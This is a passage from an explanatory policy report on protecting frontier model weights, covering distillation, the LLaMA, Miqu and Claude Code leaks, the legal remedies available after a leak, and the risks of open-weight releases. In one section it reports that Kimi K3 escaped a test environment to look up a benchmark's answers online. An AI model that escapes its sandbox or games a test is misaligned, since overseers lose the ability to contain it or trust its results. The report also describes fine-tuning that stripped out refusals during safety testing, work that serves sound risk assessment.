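The same platforms had another serious failure, this time involving authorized users. From May 2025 to April 2026, traffic from the companies that supplied human feedback ran without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. These classifiers are one of the main protections in ASL-3, and they were missing for these users for almost all of its first year. About 50,000 people, vetted only by those companies, had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no worrying misuse.

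The public might never hear about a theft of weights. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced attacks by nation-states they knew of had never become public. The US state laws do not require a developer to report a theft until it has hurt someone.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a rival gain some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. The rival sends the model many questions or tasks and trains a student model on the answers. The student is usually weaker than the original, but it may be much better than anything the rival could have made alone. The rival can leave the original's refusals out of the training data, and the student runs without the original's classifiers.

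Limits on outgoing data are almost useless here. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic counted distillation as successful if the rival collected roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they produced a real improvement in high-risk skills such as coding, hacking or biology. Suppose each transcript contains 40 kilobytes of text:

10,000 × 40,000 bytes = 400,000,000 bytes, or 0.4 gigabytes

The text is 2,500 times smaller than a one-terabyte model and would take less than seven minutes to send at one megabyte per second. Sending it also looks like ordinary use of the service, because a paying customer would receive the same text.

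The developer can limit how many questions each account may ask, as RAND suggests from security level 3 (SL3) up, or look for accounts that seem to be working together. Anthropic also makes its models' answers less useful for training by giving users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text. For Fable 5, the smaller model Haiku 4.5 also shortens and rewrites many of the notes Fable writes between actions.

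Anthropic tested these defences by training models on transcripts from its own service. rud.is reports that the defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking but had mixed results in biology. Anthropic called them "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to get around them. The defences also show honest customers less of how the model reached its answer, which may make its mistakes harder to spot.

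Anthropic expects successful defences against distillation to make stealing the weights more attractive, because a rival will have fewer other ways to get the model's abilities. A developer that improves one kind of protection may therefore need to improve the other too.

A rival might also steal the research methods behind a model and use them to train its own. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that some of these methods could be explained in a brief conversation. Limits on outgoing data will not stop someone from sharing them that way.

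### What tighter security costs

Security takes staff away from other work. In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences because it thought Mythos was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. Most teams did not meet the conditions for returning to their usual work until early summer.

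The permanent burdens may be larger. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. A good interface reduces the conflict, since researchers who can run experiments through it may not miss direct access to the weights. Isolated networks are more disruptive. At SL5, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network to investigate an urgent fault.

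Anthropic's *Previous goals* shows that the company planned to list the components of an extremely secure research environment and estimate its costs by mid-May 2026. It later moved the deadline to the end of September so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements. The delay was probably sensible, because an isolated laboratory is little use if attackers can get into the company more easily by other routes. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

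By October, Anthropic was more optimistic. It said in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it had built prototype isolated environments, had run work in them to test how much productivity was lost, and planned to run some models in isolation soon. It gave no figure for the loss and had done little on the corresponding physical security.

Starting with inference makes sense, since a finished model changes less often than one in training. But the roadmap's deadline for its broad security improvements is July 2027, and Anthropic thinks its models could be automating the work of top research teams as early as the start of that year. The models for which it recommends SL4 could therefore arrive months before those improvements are finished.

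### What is reasonable when the attacker is a state

It would be unfair to call a developer negligent just because a state eventually defeated its security, since no company can match a major state's resources. RAND cites an FBI director's statement implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked on security or closely related tasks.

Comparing a developer's security with its competitors' is not a good test either. If Anthropic is right that no frontier developer can stop the most capable states from stealing its weights, every company could defend its weak security by saying that its competitors' security is weak too.

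A better test is whether the protection suits the harm the stolen model could do. SB 1047 would have taken roughly this approach. SL3 might be reasonable for a model that mainly helps office workers, but plainly inadequate for one that could help design a new pathogen. Someone would also have to check that developers comply with the law. A RAND study of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health industries found that a successful system needs capable institutions, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. A developer's promise to follow its own framework provides only some of these.

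A developer may take every practical precaution and still be unable to stop a state from stealing a model that would be catastrophic in that state's hands. If the danger is serious enough, reasonable care should include delaying training, or keeping the model on an isolated network, until the developer's defences improve, even though these options are expensive. The developer could object that the law cannot require the impossible, but it chose to train the model and could have taken either option. Anthropic's fear of falling behind is a good argument for imposing the same duty on its competitors, and the company says that outside governance of all frontier developers would be the best way to apply its recommendations.

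Governments would also have to help by sharing intelligence about attackers and perhaps by helping to build secure data centres. But a government may also be the attacker. RAND mostly assumed a foreign state acting in secret when it defined its security levels, and its researchers warn that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations.

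## The LLaMA leak and the legal means of recalling a copy

In March 2023 someone leaked LLaMA, a language model that Meta had shared only with approved researchers, and soon anyone could download it. Meta asked websites to take the copies down but eventually gave up. A developer in this position has several legal tools, but none works against everyone who holds a copy, and the quickest depends on a copyright in the weights that probably doesn't exist.

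### How LLaMA got out

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion parameters. *Runaway LLaMA*, a newsletter article, reports that researchers could request the weights if they accepted a noncommercial licence. A week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. CyberScoop reported that Meta received a request to add the link to its page on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

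Meta (2023) sent GitHub a takedown notice on March 20. Meta named one repository, llama-dl, and claimed that most or all of the copies other users had made of it ("forks") also infringed its rights. GitHub therefore applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories and published the notice the next day.

GitHub acted quickly, but the notice came 17 days after the leak. At two bytes per parameter, the largest model took up 130 gigabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, sending it would take:

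130 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 1,040 seconds, or about 17 minutes

One person using such a connection continuously for 17 days could have sent about 1,400 complete copies, and every recipient could have passed the model on.

Meta also sent a request to Hugging Face, where osanseviero announced in *Legal issue(s)* that the site was investigating it and invited both Meta and the user who had posted the material to comment publicly. Henderson and Lemley (2024) write in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that Meta gave up as copies multiplied and people began to contest its requests. The removals had made LLaMA harder to find, but they could not affect the copies users were sharing over BitTorrent.

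In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers had received the weights, how Meta had tried to stop them from spreading, and whether it had considered offering an API instead. They also complained that LLaMA, unlike ChatGPT, would write a message in which a swindler pretends to be someone's son and asks for money.

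Zuckerberg would not discuss the letter but said Meta still believed in developing AI openly, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. Meta does not seem to have published a formal answer. Later that month, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* described plans for a commercial version. In July, Meta released the weights of Llama 2 to anyone who accepted its licence.

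### Mistral's milder response

Mistral AI had a similar leak in early 2024. A model called Miqu appeared on 4chan and beat every model except GPT-4 on one benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. Miqu was an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2. The leaked version was quantised and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help to trace a copy.

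Mensch seems to have asked only for credit. In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, one commenter pointed out that Mistral had let the model stay up. Another wrote that people had already converted the file back to a more precise format, in which they could train the model further.

This was a sensible response to the loss of an old model, particularly for a company that had built its reputation on publishing weights. It would be a poor response to the loss of a dangerous one. A developer that wanted such a model back would have five main legal tools:

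| Tool | Whom it reaches | How fast | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright takedown | Websites that host a copy | Often a day or two | Sites that follow US law; the EU has its own notice rules |
| Trade-secret claim | The thief, and later holders who should have known of the theft | Days for an emergency order, years for a judgment | Most developed countries, if the developer can find the holder |
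| Contract claim | People who accepted the terms | Months or years | Wherever the other party has assets |
| Computer-crime law | The hacker | Months or years | Most countries, if they cooperate with each other |
| Court order against a host | The site named in the order | Days or weeks | The court's own country, and sites that do business there |

### Takedown notices

In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects a website from liability for its users' copyright infringement if it promptly removes material when the owner complains. This is fast because the owner can get material removed without first convincing a judge. The user can object with a counter-notice. GitHub then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the material unless the owner has sued, according to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*. A counter-notice must include the user's name and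 address, so a thief is unlikely to send one, but a researcher who believes that nobody owns the weights might.

A more recent leak shows what takedowns can achieve when a developer acts immediately. On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, but no model weights. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that the company blamed human error. Users copied the code across GitHub within hours.

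Anthropic's takedown notices initially disabled about 8,100 repositories, according to Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*. Many of these were lawful copies of a repository that Anthropic had made public. Within hours the company narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks, less than one-eightieth of the number first disabled.

The takedown requests were still too slow. A developer named Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the program in another programming language overnight. Mondaq's *AI code leak exposes the fault lines of copyright* notes that the new version was online before GitHub could process the requests, and it was still there at the end of April. Other copies went to decentralised platforms, and theinnovationattorney's *The Claude Source Code Leak* observes that no single takedown procedure could reach them there.

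Someone who fine-tunes, merges or distils a stolen model ends up with a file that no longer matches the original. The developer then has to prove that the file came from the stolen model.

### Does anyone own copyright in weights?

Henderson and Lemley doubt that American copyright covers weights, for two reasons. Copyright requires a human author, and although a developer chooses the training data and methods, an automated process sets the weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, which is roughly what weights are.

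The first reason has become stronger since they wrote. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about an AI-generated picture, the D.C. Circuit held that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Jenkins thinks the ruling may create doubts about whether copyright protects Claude Code, since Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of it.

A developer's best argument that copyright protects its weights is to compare them with object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Copying object code can infringe copyright even though hardly anyone can read it. Henderson and Lemley reply, rightly it seems, that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, while weights have no human-written original.

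The developer might also claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of its training data. But it rarely owns the data, and collecting everything on the internet involves little creativity. Or it could argue that the model contains stored copies of works it does own. AI companies would be reluctant to make that argument, because they deny it when authors sue them.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, a paper from August 2026, and Chambers' legal guide *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* both found no settled precedent on whether copyright protects model weights, and both considered protection unlikely. Meta's notice was vague about its rights, describing the company as "the copyright owner and/or the owner of exclusive rights".

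Takedown notices still work as long as nobody objects, because removing a file costs a website much less than defending a lawsuit. If somebody sends a counter-notice, the developer has to let the website restore the copy or go to court, where it might get a ruling that stops every developer from using these notices.

In the EU, copyright in weights is also doubtful, but Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* considers the EU's database right a strong candidate for protecting them. However, that right covers investment in obtaining, checking or presenting data, not in creating it, and a court might well decide that training creates the weights. The right is also available only to people and companies based in the EU, so it might help Mistral but not Meta's American parent company.

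### Trade secrets after publication

Trade-secret law suits weights better than copyright does because it doesn't require a human author. Mayer Brown's *Developing an IP Strategy for Protecting AI Assets and Outputs* lists weight values among the things trade-secret law may cover. The information must be valuable because others don't know it, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret.

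Trade secret law is the only one of the five tools that can be used against someone who got a copy from the thief and never agreed to any terms. Under US law, a company that acquires or uses weights is liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that somebody stole them. In extraordinary cases, a federal court can order marshals to seize a machine without warning its owner. The developer has to know where the machine is, so seizure would work much better against a rival company than against an anonymous 4chan user.

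Publication can destroy a trade secret. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court reversed an order that banned people from posting a program for decrypting DVDs, because the program had already spread so widely that it was probably no longer secret. The court added that an obscure or brief posting does not necessarily destroy secrecy. A developer that gets a leaked model removed within an hour might therefore keep its trade secret. Meta had very likely lost any trade secret it had in LLaMA by the time it wrote to GitHub.

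The person who leaked the weights still owes damages for destroying the secret, though few individuals could pay what a frontier model is worth.

### Contracts and licences

The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* calls contract drafting "the last real line of defence" for weights. That may be true for dealings with staff, partners and customers, but a contract binds only those who agree to it. Meta's licence bound the researchers who accepted it, but not someone who downloaded LLaMA through BitTorrent without accepting any terms.

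Mistral was in a stronger position because it knew which customer the leak came from. If its contract with the customer required the model to be kept confidential, Mistral could probably have sued for damages. It still could not have used the contract to make anyone else delete a copy.

Even people who accepted the terms may not be bound by them. American courts disagree about whether a contract can forbid copying something that copyright doesn't protect. Many follow a 1996 decision that generally allows such restrictions. But in 2022 an appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a song-lyrics website whose terms of service barred copying, against Google for copying lyrics Genius didn't own. A California judge who dismissed a similar claim in 2024 distinguished such mass-market terms from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated companies. A developer that shares weights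 before release should therefore negotiate a confidentiality agreement rather than rely on a click-through licence.

At the end of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use. Sometimes a letter is enough to get copies taken down. The Heretic project removed all its Llama derivatives after receiving a legal notice sent on Meta's behalf, according to a forum post summarised in Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*. Such a notice can work against volunteers who run a public project and don't want to fight a large company, but criminals are unlikely to comply.

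### Computer-crime law

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes unauthorised access to a computer. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who may lawfully open a file does not break this law by misusing the file. An outsider who hacks into a developer's servers and copies the weights clearly breaks the law. A researcher who had Meta's permission to download LLaMA and then leaked it probably did not, and neither did a person who later downloaded the leaked copy without accessing Meta's computers.

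An employee with permission to open the weights file might escape this law too, although taking the file could still be criminal theft of a trade secret.

Most countries have their own hacking laws, and many help each other investigate under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which Russia and China have not joined. Even where police cooperate, an arrest may come months after the theft, and the thief may have shared the weights by then.

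### Orders against hosting sites

A developer that can't identify the person who posted a model can make a claim against the website instead. In the United States, however, the law protects websites from most claims about what their users post. Intellectual-property claims are an exception, but Congress excluded the federal trade-secret statute from it. A trade-secret claim, the developer's best claim against the thief, may therefore fail against the website, and the developer may have to rely on its copyright in the model, which is doubtful.

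European law is more helpful to the developer. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host that learns of illegal content and leaves it up can lose its protection from liability, and national authorities can order the host to act. The developer would still have to show that the file is illegal, perhaps because it discloses a trade secret.

In an emergency, asking a website to remove a model may work better than legal action. A site such as Hugging Face can remove a model under its own rules, and its managers would probably not insist on a court order before removing one that helps people make biological weapons. But neither a request nor a court order to a website will remove the copies that people share through BitTorrent.

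### Duties after the weights are gone

A developer that has lost control of a copy can still do useful work, and a law could reasonably require that work. Some laws already require incident reports, at least after a theft has hurt someone.

**The developer should help websites recognise the model.** It can give them a hash, a short code calculated from the file, so they can automatically block exact copies. But changing even one number in the file changes the hash. Users converted Miqu between formats within days, so the developer should also supply tests for recognising altered versions, such as a comparison of the weights or a set of questions that the model answers in an unusual way. The Claude Code takedowns show that somebody should check the matches before the website deletes anything.

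The developer should also warn the likely victims. If the stolen model is good at breaking into hospital computers, the developer can show hospitals which weaknesses it exploits, and perhaps let their security teams use the original model to find and fix them. It may be wise to do this privately at first, since criminals would learn from a public announcement that a copy exists.

Finally, the developer should preserve evidence, including its access logs, its record of who received which copy, and whatever it needs to read any watermarks. Blumenthal and Hawley asked Meta for documents on how it had tracked LLaMA's distribution and misuse. A company can't meet such a request if it has deleted its records or never kept any.

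### Liability for harm done with a stolen copy

Suppose criminals use a stolen model to attack a hospital's computers, and patients die. The families are unlikely to get compensation from the criminals, so they sue the developer for negligence. They would have to establish five things:

1. The developer owed them a duty to take reasonable care of the weights.
2. It failed to take that care.
3. The attack would not have succeeded without that failure.
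4. The deaths were a foreseeable result, closely enough connected to the failure for the law to hold the developer responsible.
5. They suffered a kind of loss that the law compensates.

The first point is not obvious, because people generally have no duty to protect strangers from crime. Two California cases suggest where a court might draw the line. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), the state's Supreme Court held that a car owner who had left the key in the car was not liable when a thief took it and injured someone. A year later, in *Richardson v. Ham*, some young men who had been drinking started an unlocked bulldozer, could not stop it and abandoned it, and it injured people in its path. The court held that the bulldozer's owners did have a duty to secure it, partly because a runaway bulldozer is so dangerous. A powerful model seems more like the bulldozer than the car.

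On the second point, the families would have a good case if the developer had skipped cheap and ordinary protections. Their case would be much weaker if the developer had strong security and a foreign intelligence service breached it anyway.

The third point may be the hardest to prove. The families would need evidence that the criminals used this model, which the criminals might have altered and renamed. They would also have to show that the criminals could not have done the same thing with another model. If a free model was equally good at hacking, the theft may have made no difference. In LLaMA's case, a swindler could easily have written the fake message from a son in trouble without any help.

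The developer would most naturally object to the fourth point by arguing that it did not attack the hospital: a thief took the model, and criminals then chose to use it to hurt people. Courts have often held that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation between an earlier mistake and the harm.

The families can reply that the risk of such a crime was the reason to take care. Under the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a crime does not excuse someone if the risk of it is what made their conduct negligent. A developer also could not easily claim that the theft was a surprise, because frontier companies now publish documents about who might steal their models and what the thieves could do with them. The U.S. Senate letter on LLaMA similarly argued that Meta "should have known" the model would spread widely.

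That reply is convincing when one gang steals a model known to be good at hacking and soon uses it to hack a hospital. It is less convincing when the weights pass through many hands over several years and someone trains the model to do something the original could not. The developer could have foreseen that people would modify a stolen model, but perhaps not that particular result.

On the fifth point, the law clearly compensates deaths, injuries and damaged property. American courts are much more reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses, so a business that lost a week's sales because the hospital's payment system failed would probably get nothing.

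The families may have a better claim if the developer knew about the theft and kept quiet. They would have to prove that a warning would have given the hospital time to protect itself, rather than that better security would have stopped the thief. They would still need to show that the developer had a duty to warn, which is a good reason for legislators to write that duty into law.

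## OpenAI's gpt-oss and weights released to the public

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI deliberately published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whereas Meta had lost control of LLaMA through a leak. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could retrain the models for harm and that OpenAI would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access. Because OpenAI could not shut the models down after release, it tried to find out beforehand how dangerous others could make them.

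Both models are small. The larger one takes up about 65 gigabytes and runs on a single data-centre chip, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Governments have almost no control over a model that runs on a laptop, though they have some over one that needs a data centre.

### Testing the worst case

Before publishing weights, developers had usually checked how often the model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, pointed out that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker will change. Because they worked at OpenAI, they could use the company's own training methods to modify the larger gpt-oss model as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train a comparable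 model from scratch.

OpenAI began by training gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model remained as capable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, doubted that the safety training would survive two days of tampering, and OpenAI's result suggests he was right.

OpenAI then tried to make the model as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. It trained one version on specialist biology material and on searching the web, and another on "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

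OpenAI mainly tested whether the altered models reached what it calls "High" capability, which in biology means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It compared them with o3, a hosted model that it had rated below High. For biology, it also compared them with three open-weight Chinese models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2.

| Compared with | Biology version | Hacking version |
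|---|---|---|
| o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's own tests, worse on the others | Three points lower on professional-level puzzles |
| Other open-weight models | Usually the best, mostly by small margins | Not compared |
| Human experts | Better on some written questions, worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures | No human scores |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran further tests with OpenAI. On average, the biology version scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's model. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that neither version reached High.

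The version trained for hacking could not complete any of five simulated attacks on small networks without help, and the extra training had barely improved its performance. Wallace and colleagues found that most of its failures had little to do with hacking. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and stopped too early. The results were reassuring in 2025, but developers are trying to fix these weaknesses because they also make a model worse at ordinary office work.

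### What the reviewers could and could not check

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to comment on its method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It added training data on laboratory procedures, for example, and a new test based on procedures that scientists had never put online.

METR (2025) made 17 of the 22 recommendations and thought OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six it considered urgent. But the review was narrow, because OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days and did not ask METR whether it should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI asked METR to remove one reference to an earlier draft, though METR said this did not change its conclusions.

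METR's most serious complaint was that OpenAI had not published its criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it did not share them, so outsiders cannot tell how far below the High threshold gpt-oss was. The margin may have been small. By METR's account, o3 was already close to High in biology and had beaten the expert baseline on three of four tests, falling short only on finding errors in laboratory procedures.

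OpenAI admitted that the experiment also had limits. The company used fairly small training sets and simple software for running the model, and it did not try to restore the dangerous material it had filtered out of the original training data. Real attackers also have far more time than OpenAI had, and they can return to the same weights in 2028 with better methods or with training data produced by a stronger model.

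METR also raised a scenario that the test did not cover, in which a biology company retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publishes the result. An attacker could then start from the improved model without needing the money or expertise that OpenAI's hypothetical team had.

None of this shows that the release was a mistake. The test was much more demanding than counting refusals, and it probably overestimated what most criminals could do. But its result was still a forecast, and OpenAI could not recall the weights after August 5 if that forecast proved wrong.

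### What the developer can still do after release

OpenAI protects ChatGPT partly with filters on its own servers that check requests and answers. Those filters do not check gpt-oss when someone runs it on their own computer, because the requests and answers never reach OpenAI's servers. OpenAI told businesses that they might need to add their own safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products. A business with a reputation to protect may do so, but a criminal can leave them out, and closing the criminal's ChatGPT account would not affect their copy of gpt-oss.

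A licence gives OpenAI little more power. OpenAI released gpt-oss with a separate usage policy and under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence whose copyright permission is expressly irrevocable. Moonshot AI uses its own licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro, its strongest model. A developer's own licence can allow it to end a user's rights, but the developer must first discover who is misusing the model and then rely on a copyright in the weights that may not exist.

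The developer can also publish a corrected version, which honest users will often install, but the old copies still work. Someone who wants the fault will keep the faulty version, and anyone who saved it can post it again. Anthropic fixed the Fable 5 jailbreak with a server-side classifier, but OpenAI has no equivalent for gpt-oss.

Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, shows how a problem can appear after a model's weights are public. Moonshot published the weights in July 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. If K3 had been available only through Moonshot's own service, the company could have paused all use of it while engineers investigated, but with the weights public it could pause only that service.

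A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can at least delay the release and offer the model as a hosted service first. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by November 4. During those 12 days, thousands of people could use the model and Moonshot could still have cancelled the release. Twelve days is too short to discover much, but a few months of hosted use would give a developer evidence from real users, which OpenAI's laboratory test could not provide.

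### The strongest open-weight models of late 2026

By late 2026, open-weight models were far stronger than gpt-oss. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed that its weights were available by November 5. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) noted that no model with weights due for release had ever come so close to the best closed models on a widely used general index.

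*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released and 93 days behind on December 3. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates differ:

- Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.
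- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete.
- *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

The larger gap on private tests may be more revealing, since developers can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or not. The true gap may also be longer because closed developers often have stronger unreleased models. Still, all these estimates are under a year.

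The lag limits how much any shutdown order can achieve. The US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 on June 12, 2026. By November 4, less than five months later, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has a higher overall score than Fable 5 on Raschka's figures. A permanent ban would therefore have kept that general level of ability from the public for only a few months. It might have delayed public access to particular hacking skills for longer, since Moonshot says its model remains behind the best closed ones at exploiting software.

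Moonshot also tried to hold those skills back. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. On its own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. But Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%, so the released model kept most of the improvement:

(81 − 33.3) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) = 47.7 ÷ 57.2 ≈ 83%

OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's training, but the model still did about as well in biology as a comparable OpenAI model trained without that reduction. Removing data seems to achieve little when a model can work out much of the missing material from general skill.

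### Foreign releases and national law

Neither a US nor a Chinese shutdown law could make Moonshot recall Kimi from users around the world. American officials can act only against people and companies within their reach, which in practice means businesses that host Chinese models or build on them.

Many businesses use Chinese AI models. In October 2026 the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb runs Alibaba's Qwen through US-based service providers, so an order to those providers could stop its use within hours. Thomson Reuters has substantially retrained its Qwen model and runs it on its own infrastructure, so the government would have to send the order to Thomson Reuters itself.

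Neither of the bills introduced in July covers these companies well. H.R. 9917 would not cover hosting companies that earned too little from the technology, or any company that ran a copy only for its own staff. An order under H.R. 9925 would not normally bind someone who had only downloaded free weights.

The Trump administration has considered making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI, mainly to discourage them from using it. The government could also use the disclosures to find out which companies to contact if a model turned out to be dangerous, though criminals would not disclose their use.

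*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) states that a listing would effectively block Americans from accessing a company's technology without a licence. That is doubtful for published weights, because the Entity List mainly restricts what Americans send to a listed company, and downloading a free file sends the company nothing of value.

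Even a complete ban would leave the weights on computers abroad, where attackers could use them against American targets. Lawful American users, including security teams, would have to give up the model.

### The case for a limit on publication

Some people would prohibit the release of weights above a certain level of danger. California's SB 1047 would have banned release where it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Supporters of such bans argue that a developer should need stronger evidence of safety to publish weights than to host a model, because it can correct some mistakes in a hosted model later but can't correct them once the weights are public.

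OpenAI's practice partly supports this. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry but still offered it as a hosted product. It released the gpt-oss weights only after concluding that even a hostile team could not raise the model to that level. Wallace and colleagues warned that small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued, and that releasing them safely would then probably require new methods.

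The White House has taken the opposite approach. In August 2026 it told the leading AI companies about a framework for voluntary government testing before release. The framework applies to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities and leaves out American open-weight models, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Officials might include an open-weight model later if its abilities jumped. The exemption makes some sense while American open-weight models lag well behind, but testing before release matters more for a model that nobody can withdraw afterwards.

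### The case for openness

Supporters of open weights worry that if the best models exist only on the servers of a few companies, those companies and their governments could decide who uses them and on what terms. Mozilla gives the example of a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that works on a phone without a signal. In Mozilla's view, these users could not have rented what they needed from anyone.

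Anyone who has their own copy of a model is also safe from sudden withdrawal. European users of Fable 5 lost access to it in one evening because of an American decision. A hospital with its own copy of Kimi does not face that risk, although it would have to secure the copy and fix any faults itself.

The argument that open weights help defenders is also fairly strong. Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model to investigate the July breach because hosted models refused much of the work. Open weights also help safety researchers. OpenAI chose not to train gpt-oss to tidy up its written reasoning, partly so that outsiders could study whether that reasoning reveals misbehaviour.

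But attackers can use the same models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. Defenders can use GLM 5.3 to write fixes faster, but users still take time to install them.

The argument that releasing weights spreads power also has a limit. Few people can afford the hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so most will still rent access to it. They will be able to choose between companies, which makes it harder for any one company to cut off a user or raise prices. But only a small number of developers will be able to train the next model, and they may stop releasing weights whenever they like.

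These benefits justify publishing most models, but not every model, however dangerous. A te reo Māori broadcaster, for example, does not need a model that can help a novice make a pathogen. Restricting only models that pose a few severe dangers would preserve almost all the uses that Mozilla describes. The main difficulty is measuring the danger well enough to set the limit, and OpenAI's unpublished thresholds are a poor example to follow.

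### Should only added risk count?

Many defenders of open releases say regulators should consider only *marginal risk*, the danger that a new model adds to what people can already do. They argue that withholding a model protects nobody if criminals can download an equally capable one today.

OpenAI gave this argument unusual weight for gpt-oss because it would be unable to intervene after release. Marginal risk can also change quickly. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Partway through the work, Chinese developers released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which were about as good in biology as the altered gpt-oss. These releases lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss, although its capabilities had not changed.

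For one decision, that reasoning is sound. It works badly as a rule for every decision. Suppose a model becomes unacceptably dangerous at 100 points on some scale, the best open-weight model scores 70, and regulators treat an increase of five points as negligible. After six releases:

70 + (6 × 5) = 100

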